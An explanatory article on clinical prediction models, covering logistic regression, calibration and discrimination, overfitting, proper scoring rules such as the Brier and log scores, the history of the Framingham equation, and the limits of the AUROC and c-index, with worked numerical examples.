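# Calibration, discrimination and overfitting in clinical prediction models, from regression to machine learning

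## What a clinical prediction model is and how it can mislead

A clinical prediction model is a rule, usually an equation or a computer program, that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or the appearance of a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop one. This probability is the patient's predicted risk. The outcome the model predicts is called the event, and researchers code it as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Doctors use predicted risks to decide whom to test, refer or treat, often by choosing every patient whose risk is at or above a fixed value called the decision threshold.

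*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of reporting rules for studies of these models, distinguishes two uses. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present now. ADNEX, for instance, is used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a future outcome. PREDICT, for example, estimates the probability that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years. Much of the mathematics is the same for both, but researchers studying prognostic models must also wait for the outcome, and they lose track of some patients in the meantime.

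*Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing new models by 2024. The estimate is extrapolated from a random sample of 10,660 medical papers from 1995 to 2020.

### From a patient's details to a risk

The workhorse of the field is logistic regression. The analyst picks predictors x₁ to xₖ, and the software estimates a coefficient β for each, plus a constant. Multiplying and adding gives the linear predictor:

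η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

This sum can take any value, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression gets round the difficulty by treating the sum as the logit of the risk p, that is, the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p/(1−p)) = η, and therefore p = e^η / (1 + e^η)

A well-known example concerns the solitary pulmonary nodule, a single small spot on a lung scan that may or may not be cancer. Swensen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic built a model for it in *The probability of malignancy in solitary pulmonary nodules* (1997). The equation, as Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) give it in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, is:

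η = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age in years + 0.7917 × smoking history + 1.3388 × earlier cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

Spiculation means a spiky edge. It and the other yes-or-no predictors count as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Take a 65-year-old who has smoked, has never had cancer, and has a smooth-edged nodule of 15 mm in an upper lobe:

η = −6.8272 + (0.0391 × 65) + 0.7917 + (0.1274 × 15) + 0.7838 = −0.7992

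p = e^−0.7992 / (1 + e^−0.7992) = 0.4497 / 1.4497 = 0.31

So the predicted risk of cancer is 31%. If the nodule were spiky, the linear predictor would be 1.0407 higher, which would multiply the odds by e^1.0407, or about 2.8, and raise the risk to 56%. In a 40-year-old who never smoked and has a 5 mm nodule in a lower lobe, the same finding raises the risk from 1.0% to only 2.7%. A coefficient changes the logit by the same amount for every patient, but how much the risk changes depends on the starting risk, which is easy to forget when reading a table of coefficients.

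In a regression, the analyst fixes the form of the equation. The Mayo equation adds 0.1274 for each millimetre of nodule diameter, whatever the diameter and the patient's age. To let the effect vary, the analyst has to add a curve or an interaction to the equation. With a flexible model, such as a random forest or a neural network, an algorithm learns much of the form from the data. A random forest is built from decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into small groups by a series of splits on their predictors and gives each patient the proportion of events in their final group. A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Flexible models can find patterns that the analyst didn't think to specify, but they are also more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

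Regression and machine learning models can both be written as E[y | x] = f(x), which means that the expected outcome is some function of the patient's predictors (guide to the CalibrationCurves package for R). Whatever f is, it gives a number between 0 and 1, and anyone can compare that number with the patient's actual outcome without understanding f. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends the same performance measures for both kinds of model.

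### Discrimination and calibration

Seven invented patients will do for seeing what those measures pick up. Three of them had the event and four did not.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 |
| E | 0.3 | 1 |
| F | 0.2 | 0 |
| G | 0.1 | 0 |

Discrimination is how well predicted risks separate patients who have the event from those who do not. Here it is decent but imperfect. A has the highest predicted risk and had the event, while F and G have the lowest and did not. But B and D did not have the event either, and B has a higher predicted risk than C and E, who did, while D has a higher one than E. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random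 patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the proportions of patients who have the event. It can only be assessed in groups, because a single outcome cannot show that 31% was the wrong figure for the 65-year-old above. If the model is well calibrated, about 31 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 31% will turn out to have cancer. Seven patients are far too few to check this, but we can compare the total number of expected events, which is the sum of their predicted risks (3.2), with the number that occurred (3).

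Halving every predicted risk does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. But the implied number of events falls to 1.6, about half the number that occurred. A doctor who treats at a decision threshold of 0.5 would have treated A, B and C on the original figures but would now treat nobody, since the highest risk is 0.45. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but put even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

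A model can also fail in the opposite way. If it gave all seven patients a risk of 3/7, it would match the overall event rate exactly but would not distinguish one patient from another. Nobody would want that model, which is probably why researchers rarely neglect discrimination. Poor calibration is harder to notice and can directly harm patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. If its predictions are much too high, it gives false hope to couples going through a stressful treatment, however well it ranks them.

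### Development data and new patients

Researchers fit a model to data from a group of patients, called the development data (or training data in machine learning). The model's performance in these patients is a poor guide to its performance in others, because fitting adapts the model to whatever patterns the development data contain, including coincidental ones. Fitting this noise is called overfitting, and it shows up as worse performance in new patients than in the development data.

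Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show the effect by experiment. They took the records of 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 clinical trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, and fitted logistic regressions with four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten that were random noise. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. They then drew 500 samples at each of several sizes from 200 to 10,000 patients, fitted a new model to each sample, and measured its AUROC in the same patients. In small samples the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815, so a researcher with a few hundred patients could report near-perfect discrimination in good faith. In very large samples the exaggeration almost disappeared.

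Overfitting also harms calibration. It typically makes predicted risks too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. This happens because the model fits chance patterns in the development data, which spread its predictions further apart but do not hold in new patients.

Researchers therefore test models on patients whose data were not used to fit them. Internal validation estimates performance for new patients from the same population, either by holding some patients back or by resampling the development data. External validation measures performance in patients from another place, period or setting. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) explains that internal validation mainly addresses overfitting, while external validation tests whether the model generalizes.

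The Mayo model has been tested both internally and externally. Its developers fitted it to 419 patients and held back 210. Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 in the development group and 0.80 in the held-back group, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Validation of Two Models to Estimate the Probability of Malignancy* tested the model externally on 151 American veterans with lung nodules and compared it with a rival that the study's investigators had built from veterans' records. The Mayo model again had an AUROC of 0.80 and the rival had 0.73, but with so few patients the difference could easily be due to chance. Both models were poorly calibrated, with the Mayo model giving risks that were too low and the rival giving risks that were too high.

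Overfitting alone is unlikely to explain that. In the data used to develop the Mayo model, 23% of nodules were malignant, compared with 54% for the rival model. If the true proportion among the 151 veterans was somewhere in between, we would expect the errors the investigators found. A model's constant, β₀, reflects the event rate in its development data, and the predictors seldom account for all the differences between one clinic's patients and another's. Discrimination can also be worse in new patients. Du and colleagues cite an AUROC of only 0.653 for the Mayo model in Chinese patients.

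### Two heart-risk models in two million patients

A much larger comparison shows how miscalibration can affect decisions. For years British doctors estimated a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a version of the American Framingham equation that the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) had adjusted. NICE withdrew its recommendation in 2010, after QRISK, a model developed on the records of British general practices, appeared, but did not name a successor. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, compared NICE Framingham with QRISK2-2011, a later version of the British model. They had no part in developing QRISK2, and their data, from a separate database, covered 364 practices, 2,084,445 patients and 93,564 cardiovascular events between 1994 and 2008.

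QRISK2 was well calibrated except in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risks. NICE Framingham overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at all ages from 35 to 74. At the time, British guidance treated a ten-year risk of 20% or more as high. The table gives the results for people aged 35 to 74, and its last two columns are numbers of people per 1,000.

| Group and model | AUROC | At or above 20% | Of these, had the event |
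|---|---|---|---|
| Men, QRISK2-2011 | 0.771 | 110 | 18 |
| Men, NICE Framingham | 0.750 | 206 | 27 |
| Women, QRISK2-2011 | 0.802 | 48 | 8 |
| Women, NICE Framingham | 0.776 | 63 | 9 |

NICE Framingham put almost twice as many men over the threshold as the other model. The additional 96 men per 1,000 included 9 additional events. A doctor might not expect such a large difference in the number of men selected, because the models' AUROCs for men differ by only 0.021.

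Collins and Altman also report results for QRISK2 with the threshold lowered from 20% to 15%. It then selects 191 men per 1,000 and finds 27 events, as many as NICE Framingham finds by selecting 206. So of the 96 additional men NICE Framingham selects, about 81 come from its inflated scale, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by five points and is not reflected in the AUROC. Only about 15 come from poorer ranking.

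Whether it was bad to select more men depends on where the threshold ought to be, and British guidance did later lower it. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* reports that the 20% threshold lasted until 2014 and that NICE now recommends 10%. At 10%, QRISK2 would have selected 309 men per 1,000. NICE Framingham was still a problem because its error lowered the effective threshold for men from 20% to roughly 15% without anyone having decided to lower it, and because doctors were quoting men a risk that was too high.

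The study has weaknesses. The cholesterol ratio, a predictor in both models, was missing for about 78% of patients, so Collins and Altman had to fill it in statistically. Half the patients had less than 5.75 years of follow-up, and the event counts in the table appear to include only events that practices recorded in that time, so they understate ten-year risk. QRISK2 also had some advantage because it was developed in British general practice. These weaknesses could not plausibly explain the gap between 110 and 206, because both models were tested on the same patients with the same incomplete records.

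QRISK2 was better calibrated than NICE Framingham and also ranked patients better within each sex. McGorrian and Blake (2012) noted its better calibration and discrimination in *The risks in risk prediction*, the editorial that accompanied the study. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) nevertheless used the two models as an example of the one with the lower AUROC being more useful, giving AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But the first figure is for men and the second is for women, so these models are not an example of that. A well-calibrated model can still be more useful than one that ranks patients slightly better, as the halved risks of the seven patients suggest.

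Readers of the medical literature often cannot spot an error like NICE Framingham's. In Arshi and colleagues' sample, 87 of the 109 articles on new regression models reported some measure of discrimination, but only 31 gave any information on calibration. Fifteen showed a calibration plot, which graphs observed proportions against predicted risks and would have made a five-point overestimate easy to see.

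## Scoring probabilities and the first medical risk equations, 1950 to 1980

Weather forecasters had to judge probabilities before doctors did, and it was easier for them because they issue forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained. They also learned early that a bad measure can make forecasts look better than they are. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the dispute that followed. Finley's percentage included correct forecasts of no tornado, and tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who never predicted one could do just as well.

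### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about something related. A forecaster who knows the scoring system may forecast whatever scores well instead of what he believes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that temptation. For a yes-or-no outcome, its modern form is the average squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

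Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect set of predictions scores 0 and the worst possible set scores 1. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures are twice as large.) For the seven invented patients of the previous section the sum is:

0.01 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 1.36

Dividing by 7 gives a Brier score of 0.194. Most of this comes from B, who had a predicted risk of 70% but no event, and E, who had a predicted risk of 30% and did have the event. Giving everyone the average risk of 3/7 would score 0.245, so the model does only a little better. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the Brier score to 0.380, which is much worse than giving everyone the average risk.

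Brier made the same sort of comparison with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The Weather Bureau's short-range forecasters had been trying the score for several months, and Brier attributed some of their early complaints to disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

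### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if, on average, nothing beats giving the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes only a few lines. Suppose a patient's true probability of the event is q and the model gives p. The squared error will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is:

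q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the model, and it is zero only when p = q. The other term, q(1 − q), is error due to chance, which remains even when the model predicts the true probability.

The proof works only if the error is squared. If a patient's true risk is q and the predicted risk is p, the expected absolute error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a true risk of 30%, this is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest when p = 0. A developer who chose models by absolute error would therefore prefer one that predicted zero risk for all such patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) class absolute error as improper, along with the percentage of correct classifications at most of the decision thresholds that doctors would use.

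The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which machine learning researchers call log loss or cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) with respect to p. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest at p = q. The average score for the seven patients is 0.552 with their original risks, 0.683 if everyone is given a risk of 3/7, and 1.267 if the original risks are divided by ten. Both scores therefore rank these three sets of predictions in the same order here.

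The squared error and the log score penalize confident mistakes differently. If a patient with a predicted risk of 1% has the event, the squared error is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At a predicted risk of 0.01%, the squared error barely changes, but the log score doubles to 9.2, and at a predicted risk of exactly zero it is infinite. Whether such a heavy penalty is desirable probably depends on how bad it would be to tell a patient that something is impossible and be wrong. The log score also matters because logistic regression software chooses the coefficients that minimize it in the development data, and developers often train neural networks the same way.

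### Murphy's three parts

Brier also looked at 85 rain forecasts grouped by the probability stated. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters gave a probability below 20%, and only half the time when they gave 80% or more. They could evidently tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high, and a single score combines these two facts.

Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, found a way to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Put all the patients with the same predicted risk pₖ into one group. Let nₖ be the number of patients in the group, oₖ the proportion of them who have the event, and ō the event rate among all n patients. Then:

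Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

In Murphy's terms, this is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the event proportions in the groups lie from the overall rate. It is related to discrimination, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the event rate, so it is the same for every model tested on the same patients.

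Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, and 20 of them have the event. It gives another 100 a risk of 70%, and 60 of them have it. The overall event rate is 40%.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | ½(0.1 − 0.2)² + ½(0.7 − 0.6)² | 0.01 |
| Resolution | ½(0.2 − 0.4)² + ½(0.6 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 | 0.21 |

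Replacing 10% with 20% and 70% with 60% would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. Changing the two probabilities again could not lower the score further. For that, the developers would need information that separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients within the two groups. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always improve reliability, at least in principle, but cannot improve resolution. A model that gives every patient the event rate has a perfect reliability term but zero resolution, and Bröcker points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that it is easy to produce reliable forecasts that carry little information. Bröcker also extended the three-part split to proper scores in general, including the log score.

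The split is hard to use in medicine because most models give nearly every patient a different risk. Each of the seven patients forms a group of one, so every oₖ is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty (0.245), as if the model separated the patients perfectly, and the whole Brier score of 0.194 counts as miscalibration. Analysts have to pool patients with similar risks to get a sensible result, which varies with how they pool them.

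### Cox's recalibration model

The British statistician David Cox had already published a way round the grouping problem in 1958, in a four-page paper called *Two further applications of a model for binary regression*. The idea is to take the model's predicted risks in new patients and fit a second, very small logistic regression to them:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here Y is the patient's outcome, and the only predictor is the logit of the original model's predicted risk. If that model is right, a is 0 and b is 1, and the equation returns each predicted risk unchanged. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) explain the two ways researchers now fit and use the equation.

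To get the calibration slope, the software estimates a and b together, choosing the pair that gives the corrected risks the lowest log score. The slope is b. A value below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, which is a common sign of overfitting, and a value above 1 means that they are too modest. Take a slope of 0.6 with a equal to 0, and a patient whose predicted risk is 90%:

logit(0.9) = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197

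0.6 × 2.197 = 1.318

e^1.318 / (1 + e^1.318) = 0.79

The corrected risk is 79%. By the same arithmetic a predicted 10% becomes 21%, while 50% stays where it is.

To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. This shifts every patient's logit by the same amount, so that the corrected risks add up to the number of events that occurred. The intercept is positive if the original risks were too low on average and negative if they were too high.

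The intercept a from the first fit is the corrected logit for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, and there may be no such patient, so estimating the intercept we want takes a separate step. For example, if the slope is 0.6 and the model is exactly right for patients with a predicted risk of 2%, where nearly all the patients are, then a is about −1.6. That looks like gross overestimation even though the typical patient's predicted risk is correct.

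Van Calster and colleagues estimated both numbers for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in the 894 women described earlier. The slope was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the predicted risks was about right. The intercept was 0.81, which means the odds of cancer were on average about 2.2 times (e^0.81) what the model implied. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a corrected risk of about 20%. In total there were 23% more cancers than predicted. The two-parameter equation can also be used to correct a model's predictions, and machine learning researchers use a similar one called Platt scaling.

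### The Framingham equation

Medicine had few predicted risks to check in 1958. A study of heart disease in Framingham, Massachusetts, changed that. It began in 1948 and recruited 5,209 men and women, according to NIH's *Framingham Heart Study* (2025). By 1961 the study's investigators had linked high blood pressure and high cholesterol to heart disease and popularized the term "risk factor".

The usual way to consider several risk factors at once was cross-classification, which meant sorting people into cells such as "older, high blood pressure, low cholesterol, smoker" and counting the cases of disease in each. This worked poorly for more than a few factors because the number of cells grows so quickly. Seven risk factors with three levels each make 3⁷ = 2,187 cells, or an average of fewer than three Framingham participants per cell, and most cells would contain no cases.

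Truett, Cornfield and Kannel (1967), in *A multivariate analysis of the risk of coronary heart disease in Framingham*, used a logistic equation instead, so that they needed only one coefficient per risk factor and a constant. They did not fit it the way software does today. Jerome Cornfield derived the equation from what statisticians call a discriminant function, as Amstat News' *Tribute to Jerome Cornfield* records. With one predictor x, such as blood pressure, the derivation is short. Assume that x follows a normal distribution with mean μ₁ in people who develop the disease and μ₀ in those who do not, with the same variance σ² in both. Bayes' rule says that the log odds of disease at a given x are a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities, which is:

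[(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ² = x(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² + a constant

The x² terms cancel, leaving a logistic equation with the coefficient (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ². If systolic blood pressure averaged 145 in future cases and 135 in everyone else, with a standard deviation of 20, the coefficient would be 10/400 = 0.025 per unit of pressure. With several predictors, the calculation needs only their means, variances and correlations, and some algebra, which was an advantage when computing was expensive. The method's weakness is its assumption that predictors are normally distributed, which cannot be true of a yes-or-no predictor such as smoking.

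Truett and colleagues checked the result by sorting the participants into tenths by predicted risk and comparing the expected number of cases in each tenth with the number that occurred. A calibration plot shows the same comparison as a graph. The comparison could not reveal overfitting because it used the same people whose data had produced the coefficients. Poor agreement would still have counted against Cornfield's assumptions, because his method, unlike modern logistic regression, does not guarantee that the expected and observed totals match in the development data.

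Researchers then tested the Framingham equation in people outside the Framingham study. *Multivariate prediction of coronary heart disease in the Western Collaborative Group Study* (1976) reports on 3,154 men working for ten companies in California, of whom 257 developed coronary heart disease in eight and a half years. The number of cases did not differ significantly from the number the equation predicted. With 257 cases, chance alone could move the total by about 30 in either direction, so the result is evidence against a large error but not a modest one. Nor did agreement in California guarantee accuracy in other places and times, and the equation later overestimated the risks of British men.

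Framingham's investigators meanwhile made the equations usable by doctors. *A general cardiovascular risk profile* (1976) gave a single function for several cardiovascular diseases that needed only cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking history, an electrocardiogram and a test of glucose intolerance. *Composite scoring* (1987) argues that counting a patient's risk factors tends to miss people with several slightly abnormal results, none bad enough to count alone, whereas an equation adds the small increases together. It also reports that close to half of all cardiovascular events occurred in the tenth of people with the highest predicted risks.

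### The limits of a single score

The Brier score could have summarized all of this in one number per equation, but the number is hard to interpret. A model that predicts the event rate for every patient scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event, 0.09 when a tenth do, and 0.0099 when one in a hundred does. A score of 0.05 would be excellent in the first group but worse than predicting the event rate in the last. Dividing a model's Brier score by the score of this uninformative model and subtracting the result from 1 gives the scaled Brier score, which is 0 for a model no better than the event rate and 1 for a perfect one. The predictions for the seven patients have a scaled score of 0.21. Scaling makes the zero point meaningful, but Van Calster and colleagues find that the values still have no intuitive interpretation, and they recommend overall scores mainly for comparing models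 on the same data.

The Brier score also does not show what is wrong with a model. Halving the seven patients' risks gives a score of 0.241, almost the same as the 0.245 for giving everyone a risk of 3/7. Doubling the halved risks would return the score to 0.194, but no adjustment to a model that gives everyone the same risk could separate the patients.

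## How well a model ranks patients, from 1982 onwards

How well a model separates patients depends only on the order in which it ranks them. The standard way to judge that order is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection, the study of how well people and instruments distinguish faint signals from noise. An observer who reports a signal on weak evidence catches nearly all the real ones but raises many false alarms, while a cautious observer raises few false alarms but misses more real signals. An ROC curve plots real signals caught against false alarms at every level of caution, so that differences in caution are not mistaken for differences in ability.

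For a prediction model, lowering the decision threshold is the equivalent of becoming less cautious. The vertical axis shows sensitivity, the proportion of patients with the event who are at or above the threshold. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, which is the same proportion among patients without the event. Take the seven invented patients and lower the threshold past them one at a time, from A at 0.9 to G at 0.1. The curve goes up by a third for each of the three patients who had the event (A, C and E) and right by a quarter for each of the four who did not. Its height is 1/3 for the first quarter of the way across, 2/3 for the second quarter and 1 for the rest, so the area under it is:

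(1/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 0.75

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Pairing each of the 3 patients who had the event with each of the 4 who did not gives 12 pairs. A has a higher predicted risk than B, D, F and G, C has a higher one than D, F and G, and E has a higher one than F and G, so the model ranks 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, or 0.75. The two methods agree because each pair corresponds to a rectangle on the graph, a third high and a quarter wide, which lies under the curve if the model ranks the pair correctly. Dividing every risk by ten leaves the same 9 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC does not change.

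### What Hanley and McNeil added

By the early 1980s radiologists were using ROC curves to compare imaging systems, but they mostly compared the curves by eye. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained what the area under the curve means and how to calculate its margin of error. Both came from older results. Green and Swets had shown in the 1960s that the area equals the chance that an observer given one signal and one sample of noise will correctly identify the signal. In 1975 Bamber connected the area with the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another.

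Hanley and McNeil's example was one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems.

| Rating | Patients without disease | Patients with disease |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely normal | 33 | 3 |
| Probably normal | 6 | 2 |
| Questionable | 6 | 2 |
| Probably abnormal | 11 | 11 |
| Definitely abnormal | 2 | 33 |

These make 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. If a tie counts as half, the reader ranked 2,642 of them correctly, which gives an area of 0.893. The calculation does not assume any particular distribution of ratings, so it works just as well for predicted risks. The standard error was 0.032, so the true area could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.83 to 0.96. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90, a study that tested two systems on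 different people would need 176 patients with the disease and 176 without it for each system.

They also warned that the area doesn't account for how common the disease is or how serious each kind of error is, and that two quite different curves can cross and have the same area. In *The use of the area under the ROC curve*, Bradley (1997) brought the measure into machine learning, testing six algorithms on six medical data sets.

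### Survival times and the c-index

Also in 1982, in *Evaluating the yield of medical tests*, Harrell, Califf and colleagues proposed judging a test by how much it adds to what doctors already know from a patient's history, examination and routine procedures. When they applied this to the treadmill exercise test in patients with suspected coronary artery disease, the test added surprisingly little to the prognosis. Statisticians cite the paper as the origin of the concordance index, or c-index, which extends pair counting to patients with different lengths of follow-up.

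The c-index is the proportion of usable pairs of patients in which the patient who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. A pair is usable only if the patient with the shorter recorded time had the event, because otherwise nobody knows who had it first. Suppose one patient dies after two years, a second is alive when the study loses touch with her after three, and a third dies after five. The first patient died before the other two and forms a usable pair with each of them. The second and third do not form a usable pair, because the second may have died before or after the third.

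The c-index is a reasonable measure if the aim is to predict who will have the event sooner. But most models used in practice predict the risk of the event by a fixed time, such as ten years, and the c-index is the wrong measure for them. If one patient dies after two years and another after five, both have died within ten, so it isn't an error for a ten-year model to give the second patient the higher risk, but the c-index counts the pair as wrongly ranked.

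Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, showed that a wrong model can have a higher c-index than the true risks. They invented a population in which a marker affects when patients have the event, but everyone has the same 63% risk of having it by a certain time, say one year. Among those who have it within the year, patients at one end of the marker's range tend to have it earlier than patients at the other end. The true one-year risks have a c-index of 0.5 because they are all equal and cannot rank patients. A Cox model (the usual regression for survival times) based on the marker has a c-index of 0.619, even though it predicts differences in one-year risk that do not exist.

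Blanche and colleagues instead propose an AUROC for the chosen time, which uses only pairs in which one patient has the event before that time and the other does not. In the invented population, this AUROC is 0.5 for both models. They also prove that no model using the same information can have a higher AUROC than the true risks.

It is less clear how often the c-index misleads anyone in practice. The invented population is an extreme case, and the problem cannot arise if the patients at higher risk at one moment are at higher risk throughout, as a simple Cox model assumes. Blanche and colleagues think this assumption is often unrealistic over long follow-up, and it is hard to test. The choice of measure also made a large difference in their real examples. In one data set with up to 17 years of follow-up, a Cox model had a five-year AUROC of 0.813, while its c-index over the whole period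 was either 0.822 or 0.672, depending on how they allowed for patients with incomplete follow-up. Some versions of the index let the ranking of patients change over time, but *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) notes that the best-known of these has a similar flaw when researchers use it to judge whole predicted survival curves.

### Why the AUROC changes from place to place

It is harder to rank patients who are alike. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, turned this into a formula for a model with one predictor:

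AUROC = Φ(σβ/√2)

Here β is the predictor's coefficient, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula assumes that the predictor is normally distributed with the same σ in patients with and without the event, as Cornfield assumed for Framingham. Under this assumption, the AUROC does not depend on the event rate. In the earlier blood pressure example, β was 0.025 and σ was 20, so the AUROC is Φ(0.354) = 0.64. In a clinic where patients' blood pressures vary less, with a σ of 10, the AUROC would be only 0.57, even though the coefficient is just as correct.

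With several predictors, the standard deviation of the linear predictor replaces σβ. Austin and Steyerberg tested this on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario, using a model with more than 30 predictors of death within 30 days. The formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the true figure was 0.853. The formula was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 when the true figure was 0.759, probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

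Studies of real models mostly find that the c statistic is higher when patients vary more. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis by Pennells and colleagues in which the c statistic of a coronary heart disease model rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of many external validations, found that c statistics for women were highest in the studies with the most varied participants, but found no such trend for men.

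A fall in AUROC at a new hospital could mean that the model is wrong there or just that the patients are more alike. In simulations by Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), reported in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when the patients were a quarter less varied and the predictor's true effect was unchanged. It stayed at 0.92 when the patients were 50% more varied but the true effect was a third weaker. The second result is more worrying, because a researcher who saw the same AUROC in both places would probably conclude that the model worked just as well in the new one.

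An analyst can tell the two causes apart by comparing the model's actual AUROC in the new patients with a benchmark, the AUROC it would have in those patients if all its predicted risks were correct. To calculate the benchmark, the analyst replaces the real outcomes with random ones, drawn so that a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the event in about 30% of the draws, and then calculates the AUROC on those. In the simulation with more varied patients, the benchmark was 0.96, well above the actual 0.92.

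Nieboer and colleagues then took a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in its development data, and tested it in 14 other studies. Its AUROC in those studies ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. Two of them gave nearly identical values, 0.68 and 0.69, but their benchmarks were 0.69 and 0.74. The patients in the first study were harder to separate, whereas in the second the predictors did not have the effects that the model assumed. A figure such as the Mayo model's 0.653 in Chinese patients is hard to interpret without a benchmark.

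### Why a strong risk factor adds so little

Epidemiologists usually regard a factor that triples the odds of a disease as a strong one. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, worked out what it can do as a test. For a yes-or-no marker with sensitivity S and false positive rate F:

odds ratio = [S/(1 − S)] × [(1 − F)/F]

If a marker has an odds ratio of 3 and flags a proportion F = 10% of people without the disease, the proportion S of cases it detects is given by S/(1 − S) = 3 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/3, so it detects only 25% of cases. A marker with the same odds ratio that detects 80% of cases also flags 57% of people without the disease.

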